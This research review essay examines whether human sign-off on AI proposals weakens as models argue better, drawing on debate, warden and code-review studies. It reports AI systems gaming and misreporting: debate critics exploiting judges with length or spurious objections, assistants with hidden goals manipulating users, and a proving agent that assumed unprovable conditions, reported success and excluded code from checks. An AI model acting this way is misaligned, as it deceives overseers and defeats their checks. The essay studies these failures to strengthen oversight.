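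A cleaner test would hold the evidence fixed and change only the wording. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) takes this approach, with one plan that fixes the facts, citations and conclusion of each debate turn and another that controls the style.

Unequal advocates could undo much of the benefit of opposition. A 73% win rate corresponds to an advantage of about 1 in log-odds. If the model defending a flawed proposal had that advantage over its opponent, the flawed-approval rate in Rahman and colleagues' debates would rise from 30% to 54%, not far below the 63% with no opponent. This estimate combines results from AI judges of legal cases and people judging medical claims, so it is only a rough guide to how much an unequal contest might matter.

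### Training models to debate

Developers can also use debate to train a model, so that no debate is needed at sign-off. They hope the model will learn that opponents expose its mistakes, and will then answer honestly even without an opponent.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on mathematics problems. A model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a solution, and the same model then acted as a critic, arguing that the solution was wrong. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read both and voted eight times on whether the answer was correct. If six votes favoured the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the known correct answers only to measure the results.

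For comparison, they trained a solver without a critic. It learned to win the judge's approval with wrong answers, much like the models that Wen and colleagues trained on human approval. The judge approved more and more solutions while fewer of them were correct. With a critic, the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones for much longer.

The solver trained with a critic peaked at 74.7% accuracy, compared with 72.6% for one trained without a critic and 77.3% for one trained directly on the right answers. The two-point gain is small, but accuracy also held up as training continued. That matters more, because developers wouldn't know when to stop training in fields where nobody can check the answers.

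This success depended on keeping the critic brief. In early runs with no word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words solved the problem but stopped the critic from explaining complicated objections properly. Kenton and colleagues think training debaters will probably teach them to exploit the judge unless developers add restrictions such as word limits.

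Kenton and colleagues also describe a similar experiment by Wells and others, published in 2026, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to convince the judge with spurious objections. In both experiments, the critic could win without being right. The problems Wells and others used were easier, and their model could already solve most of them. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and others limited the length of the model's reasoning to weaken it.

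Unlike a persuasive proposer, a critic like that leads the judge to reject sound work. If most of its objections at sign-off turn out to be empty, approvers will probably start to ignore them and may then miss a real one.

Weakening the judge led to faster exploitation, but letting the solver reply to the critic offset this. The result is mildly encouraging for human oversight, where the judge can't be upgraded as models improve. However, people have different weaknesses from a small language model, and mathematics is a favourable subject because a critic can point to the exact line with the error.

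Buhl (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, gives four conditions that would have to hold for debate training to justify trusting an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent must have become good at debate, being good at debate must mean being mostly honest, the agent must stay honest while in use, and its work must tolerate some errors. The critics that won with length or spurious objections are evidence against the second condition, at least when the judge is weak.

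### An AI reviewer that warns the approver

A second model can help without arguing for the opposite answer. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested a *warden*, a model that reads the conversation between a person and an AI assistant and privately alerts the person to possible manipulation. The warden can't block anything or access the assistant's private reasoning.

In the main experiment, 120 people each made four decisions with help from an AI assistant. Two of each person's assistants were honest, and two had a hidden goal, such as getting the person to hire the weaker candidate or buy a fund with high fees. People were free to ignore the warden's warnings, but the warden still had a large effect. The manipulative assistants succeeded 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one, a change of about −1.5 in log-odds.

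One of the four tasks closely resembled sign-off. A programming agent helping to build a website tried to get permission to read and change everything in the user's home folder, and the warden reduced its success rate by 39 percentage points. The warden did worst on the hiring task, where the reduction of 19 points could be due to chance.

The warden was a weaker model than the manipulative assistant. In simulated conversations where AI models played the people, manipulation succeeded 34.7% of the time without a warden, 13.5% with a weak one and 10.8% with one as capable as the manipulator. A weak warden may help because noticing pressure or a one-sided comparison is easier than resisting it or working out the right decision. Telling the simulated person to be sceptical also worked fairly well, though several wardens did better.

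Wardens also raised false alarms. With an honest assistant, people made the intended decision 8.6 percentage points less often when they had a warden. Not all of these changes were bad, since some people who refused access to a whole folder offered to share only the files the assistant needed.

Still, false alarms would matter a lot if manipulation were rare. In 1,000 decisions, 30 of them involving a manipulative assistant, a warden this good would prevent about 10 bad decisions and change about 83 that were going well. That would be worthwhile only if a bad decision did at least eight times as much harm as a false alarm. An organisation could use a warden only for its riskiest decisions, or tune it to intervene less often.

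None of the manipulative assistants had trained against a warden. The debate experiments suggest that a model that gains from getting past a weaker reviewer may learn to do so, and it might then manipulate people in ways the warden doesn't recognise. Wachowiak and colleagues also don't know how much of the benefit came from the warden's advice and how much from people being more careful because a warden was present.

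### When both sides miss the same flaw

In the debates that Carro's and Rahman's teams ran, one side always had to defend the truth. At sign-off, nobody knows in advance whether a proposal has a flaw, so the opponent has to find any flaw itself. An opponent is therefore most useful when it has evidence or knowledge that the approver lacks, argues roughly as well as the proposer, and raises a point that the approver can check.

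If both models miss a flaw, their debate won't alert the approver to it. Suppose, using Rahman and colleagues' figures, that people approve 30% of flawed proposals when an opponent points out the flaw and 63% when nobody does. If the opponent misses half of the flaws, people will approve about 46% of these proposals. If it misses all of them, the rate returns to 63%, and could go higher if people check less carefully because they believe someone else has checked.

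Two copies of one model are especially likely to miss the same things. The best evidence comes from Carro and colleagues' panels of AI judges. When most judges were copies of one model with the same mistaken belief, voting preserved the mistake, and adding more copies didn't help. Carro and colleagues also cite theoretical work by Voudouris and others, which concludes that a dishonest debater can exploit errors the judges share and that a varied panel may reduce the risk.

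An AI critic from a different company should help, but perhaps less than one would hope. Different companies train their models on similar text, which may be why AI judges so often shared the debaters' opinions in the earlier experiment on models defending what they believe. It is safer to use a check that doesn't depend on a model's opinion, such as running the code on real data or asking a specialist who hasn't read the proposal's arguments.

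Planted flaws can show what the opponent misses as well as what the approver misses. Some should come from mistakes that reached real users, because both the models and the approvers missed those.

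## Will human sign-off weaken as models argue better?

To test whether sign-off weakens as models argue better, researchers could have reviewers spend the same amount of time on the same flawed proposals, and vary only how skilled the model arguing for approval is. If reviewers approve more of the proposals when the model is more skilled, sign-off has become a weaker check.

The flaws and the reviewers' time have to stay fixed because both are changing in practice. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, and people who receive more proposals have less time for each. An organisation's count of bad approvals can therefore rise or fall for reasons unrelated to how well the models argue.

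### A worked example

Suppose reviewers approve 20% of flawed proposals, which is −1.39 in log-odds. Models then improve as advocates by 0.89, the estimated effect of a clearly better lawyer in the study of Justice Blackmun's grades. The new log-odds are −0.50, so reviewers approve about 38% of flawed proposals. Over the same period, the share of proposals with a flaw falls from 10% to 2%:

| | Before | After |
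| --- | --- | --- |
| Proposals | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Flawed proposals | 100 | 20 |
| Flawed-approval rate | 20% | 38% |
| Flawed proposals approved | 20 | About 8 |
| Flawed proposals stopped | 80 | About 12 |

Sign-off is now a weaker check, but the organisation makes fewer than half as many bad approvals. Flaws are so rare that reviewers could approve everything and let through only 20 flawed proposals. A manager who counts failures would see an improvement and might never notice that the check had weakened.

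An increase in the number of proposals could cancel the improvement. Reviewers would approve about 15 flawed proposals out of 2,000, and the number would return to 20 at roughly 2,640 proposals. The improvement would also disappear if the share of flawed proposals fell only to about 5%, or if each remaining flaw did more than 2.6 times as much harm. Flaws could plausibly do more harm if organisations give better models more important work.

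The remaining flaws may also be harder to spot. If better models stop making obvious mistakes, reviewers might approve 50% of the flawed proposals that remain, even without better arguments. If better arguments then added 0.89 to the log-odds of approval, that rate would rise to 71%, or about 14 bad approvals per 1,000 proposals.

The courtroom figure may be a poor guide to sign-off. It probably reflects the strength of the cases as well as the skill of the lawyers, and the justices also heard an opponent who could point out weaknesses. A reviewer who hears only the model could be easier to sway than the justices were, while one who can run a test could be much harder to sway. Other estimates vary widely. The gap between Texas defence lawyers at the 10th and 90th percentiles was 0.24 in log-odds, which would raise the approval rate for flawed proposals from 20% to only 24%. Wen and colleagues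 found a change of 0.99 after training a small model on human approval, which would raise the rate from 20% to 40%.

### The case for weakening

Most AI proposals have no opposing advocate, and experts miss many mistakes even when nobody is trying to mislead them. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors, a flawed-approval rate of 56%, and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of two-point errors and only 55% of four-point errors. Doubts about an AI rating did not reliably lead experts to change their own. They revised 21% of their own ratings when the AI was wrong and 17% when it was right.

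Explanations may lead people to follow a model when it is wrong. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted either whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and most also saw an explanation that was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive. People followed the model more often with a neutral explanation than with none. Their accuracy did not improve, because much of the increase seemed to come from cases where the model was wrong.

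Making the explanations more persuasive did not increase reliance further, and the extremely persuasive ones had less effect than the neutral ones. But the extremely persuasive explanations contained exaggerated and manipulative language, which a skilled advocate would avoid, so the experiment is better evidence that explanations encourage people to accept wrong answers than that persuasion has a limit.

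AI writing can also deprive reviewers of a useful clue to quality, even when it doesn't persuade them. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied programmers' applications on Freelancer.com, a website for short-term jobs. Before language models, a more carefully tailored application was a sign that the worker would do the job well. Employers valued an increase of one standard deviation in tailoring as much as a $26 cut in price, on bids of $30 to $250. After AI writing tools spread, tailoring no longer predicted success, and employers were willing to pay much less for it.

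The employers were right to stop rewarding tailored applications, but they had little else to go on. When Galdin and Silbert simulated the older market with no information from applications, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Something similar could happen at sign-off if newer models stop contradicting themselves when they are wrong, because even sceptical reviewers would lose that clue.

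The volume of AI work is growing faster than people's capacity to check it. Kusumegi and colleagues, whose data end in mid-2024, found that authors who started using language models produced 36% to 60% more papers, depending on the archive. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of agents a topic but no ideas, and told them to make progress. Within weeks, the agents produced notes, proofs and draft papers that the two researchers estimate they would need months to review. They found no major scientific error in the part they checked. They argue that peer review assumes an author has already checked the work, and that this first check disappears when authors can't keep up with their own agents.

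*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company that set out to double the number of changes each programmer completed, and did so in ten months. By the end, the company attributed about 90% of changes to AI, and each reviewer was handling about twice as many as before. Automated review covered more changes than human review did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. Yet the share of changes that programmers later had to reverse or repair did not rise.

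This could be a real case of the worked example, where the human check weakens but results get no worse. The code may have improved, or the automated reviewers may have caught what people missed. However, reversals and repairs reflect only the flaws that somebody noticed, and some security flaws stay hidden for years.

Experience with agents may also make reviewers less careful. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 11,429 reviews of agents' code by 400 people. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in people's earliest reviews to 42.4% in their latest, while comments per review fell by 22%. Reviews of human-written code in the same projects did not become more lenient. Yu and colleagues think reviewers were probably becoming less careful, but they did not measure the code's quality. All the agents received updates during the study, so the code may have improved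 and reviewers may have been right to approve more.

Data on whether anyone reviews agents' code seem to conflict. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* found that unreviewed agent changes had become much rarer, while *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports less human review where there is more evidence of automation. Among the contributors who submitted the most changes, fewer than 30% of changes had a human reviewer other than the author. The findings may differ because the first study gives each project equal weight, while the second gives more weight to projects with more changes. Review could be becoming more common in a typical project while the largest producers of code get less of it.

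Having less time per proposal makes reviewers depend more on the model's summary, though it does not by itself meet the definition of a weaker sign-off.

Reviewers may also get less out of the same amount of time. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing agents erodes the skills that oversight requires. A programmer who no longer writes code gets less practice at spotting a bad design, and a newcomer may never learn to spot one. The argument goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that automation leaves operators least prepared when they have to step in. Mitchell and colleagues draw on research into many kinds of automation, so it is still uncertain how quickly reviewers of AI agents lose their skills.

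### The case for holding

Models can't become more persuasive without limit. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the models' advantage over elite debaters disappeared at human speed and message length, so an organisation can make a model less persuasive by limiting how much it writes. The organisation can also have models request approval less often, which would leave reviewers more time for each request. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, asks for confirmation before actions with real consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites and refuses some high-risk tasks. Microsoft has argued that only uncertain or high-impact actions should go to a person.

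**Learned distrust.** People can learn to ignore a bad adviser if they find out when it was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with an AI assistant. In the first four conversations, some assistants always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. The table shows how often the assistant then persuaded people:

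| | Assistant had always been right | Assistant had always been wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People learned the correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| People received no feedback | 38% | 48% |

Four bad experiences were enough to make most people resist the assistant when they got feedback, but people who got no feedback were no less willing to follow an assistant that had been wrong every time. Software reviewers often get feedback within days, when the program works or breaks. Someone who approves a research plan or a policy may wait years for feedback, and may never learn whether a rejected alternative would have done better.

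Even with feedback, it is harder for reviewers to learn to catch a real model's errors than those of an assistant that is always wrong. A model that is right 98% of the time gives them very few failures to learn from, and since distrusting it in general would be foolish, they need to recognise the 2% of cases where it is wrong.

University admissions show that distrusting AI is different from judging well. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) analyses 7,462 applications to a US master's programme. AI improved the essays, but applicants who used it were about 3.5 percentage points less likely to get in than otherwise similar applicants. The estimated penalty rose to about 6 points after also accounting for essay quality. In a separate test, admissions officers could partly tell AI essays from human ones. Given one of each, they would be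 more suspicious of the AI essay about 70% of the time.

So experts don't automatically reward good writing, and may penalise it if they suspect a machine produced it. But the programme banned AI, which gave officers a reason to mark those essays down. At sign-off, the reviewer already knows that AI wrote the proposal. A reviewer who distrusted all AI work would approve fewer bad proposals, but also fewer good ones.

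Other AI models can find many of the flaws that people miss. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but all the systems together caught 93. Using several critics helps a lot because they miss different errors. Litvak did not count false alarms, and these could make the combined list of objections too long to be useful.

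All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. This is worrying because leaving something out is one of the easiest ways for an advocate to mislead. It is another reason to give a critic the agent's full records.

An AI check can outperform people by so much that their approval adds little protection. When Anthropic tested its automated check on the same dangerous commands it had shown to 1,053 testers, the check blocked 937 and the testers refused 143. The testers caught only six that the check had missed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943. The overall safeguard can therefore stay strong even if human review weakens. Anthropic was testing its own product, and an attacker who studies the check may find ways around it. Still, the check's success rate did not fall during long sessions, unlike the testers'.

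**Tests and proofs.** The best protection against a persuasive argument is a result that does not depend on it. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had agents write security software in SPARK, a programming language designed for mathematical proof. A separate program checked 49,280 conditions, such as whether the software could ever read outside its allotted memory. This program will not accept a faulty proof, however well an agent defends its code. Philipp estimates, from a single rough comparison, that the work took 20 to 40 times less human supervision than comparable work by hand.

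The agent could still change what it had to prove. Early in the project, it told the checker to assume conditions it couldn't prove, then reported success. Philipp noticed and banned this, but the agent later excluded parts of the code from checking. In another case, the agent put two values in the wrong order when calculating an encryption key. The software passed every proof because nobody had asked for a proof that the order was correct. The mistake showed up only when the program tried to exchange encrypted messages with standard software.

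People therefore still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (2026) gives a simple example. Suppose a library of proofs defines "prime" as a prime number greater than 3. A computer can then correctly prove that every "prime" leaves a remainder of 1 or 5 when divided by 6, but a reader who takes the word in its usual sense will wrongly believe this of 2 and 3. Each definition like this is easy to check, but large libraries contain too many for anyone to read.

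Formal proof is also becoming practical for more software. In *Vero* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote code and proved that it met 87.3% of the required specifications. Proving everything for a whole project was much harder, because the proofs had to share intermediate results. Newer models can probably do better. But many decisions will still be impossible to check this way, since nobody can write a specification for a wise policy or a promising line of research.

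### Forecasts to the end of 2028

Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026), in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, surveyed eight researchers, who disagreed widely about where AI persuasion of overseers is most dangerous.

A forecast about whether sign-off will weaken could be tested by giving professional reviewers a fixed set of flawed proposals in their own field, with a fixed time for each. The best public model of December 2026 would make the strongest case it can for approval to half of the reviewers, and the best public model of December 2028 would do so for the rest. Sign-off would have weakened if reviewers in the second group approved flawed proposals at a rate at least 5 percentage points higher than the first. If the first group's rate is 30% or 56%, a 5-point rise is an increase of only a little over 0.2 in log-odds.

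Here, a decision is checkable if the reviewer can settle the main question with a test or proof in the time available. It is opposed if a critic about as capable as the proposer sees the same evidence and argues against approval. The critic and proposer come from the same year, so both improve over time.

| Decision | Chance that sign-off weakens | What would raise the estimate | What would lower it |
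| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checkable, opposed | 10% | Critics often miss planted omissions even with the full records | Critics find nearly all new kinds of planted flaw |
| Checkable, unopposed | 25% | Reviewers accept agents' excuses for failed tests | Independent tests run automatically before anyone reads the proposal |
| Not checkable, opposed | 30% | Debates between newer models leave people less accurate | People get more from debates as both models improve |
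| Not checkable, unopposed | 65% | Newer models win more approvals for the same flawed plans | Experts given regular feedback learn to reject flawed plans |

These numbers are estimates based on judgement, because no published study seems to have measured how often experts approve the same flawed proposals when successive generations of commercial models argue for them.

The estimate is highest for decisions such as approving a research plan on the proposer's word alone, because developers mostly have to train models for such work on what looks good, and the reviewer gets little feedback. The estimate would be higher, but gains in persuasion seem to be slowing, and reviewers already approve many flawed plans. The flawed plans they still reject may have problems that no argument can excuse.

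An opponent should roughly halve the risk for such decisions, since a better proposer would face a better critic. But two excellent advocates might sound equally convincing. In the COVID-19 debates, people accepted 30% of wrong answers when a second model argued against them. If people could only guess between stronger models, that figure would rise towards 50%, even with evenly matched models. An organisation that pairs its best agent with a cheap critic should expect a risk closer to 65%.

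When a reviewer can check the work, the main danger is that they trust the agent's account instead. The agent may choose easy tests or explain away a failure, and a more skilled agent will do both more convincingly. The estimate without an opponent is therefore 25%, even though a decisive test exists. A critic that runs the test itself and points to the result removes most of this risk. The remaining 10% is mainly for flaws in the specification, where the work passes every test but does the wrong thing.

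All four estimates apply only if a person still decides. In August 2026, Anthropic began making its automated check the default for many users of Claude Code, instead of asking them to approve each action. By the end of 2028, many routine decisions may have no human sign-off.

Organisations can run a version of the test now by comparing a 2025 model with a current one on the same planted flaws. They would need about 1,500 independent judgements per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 56% to 61%. Sharing a set of flawed proposals would make the test cheaper, but they would have to keep the set private so that developers couldn't train models on it.
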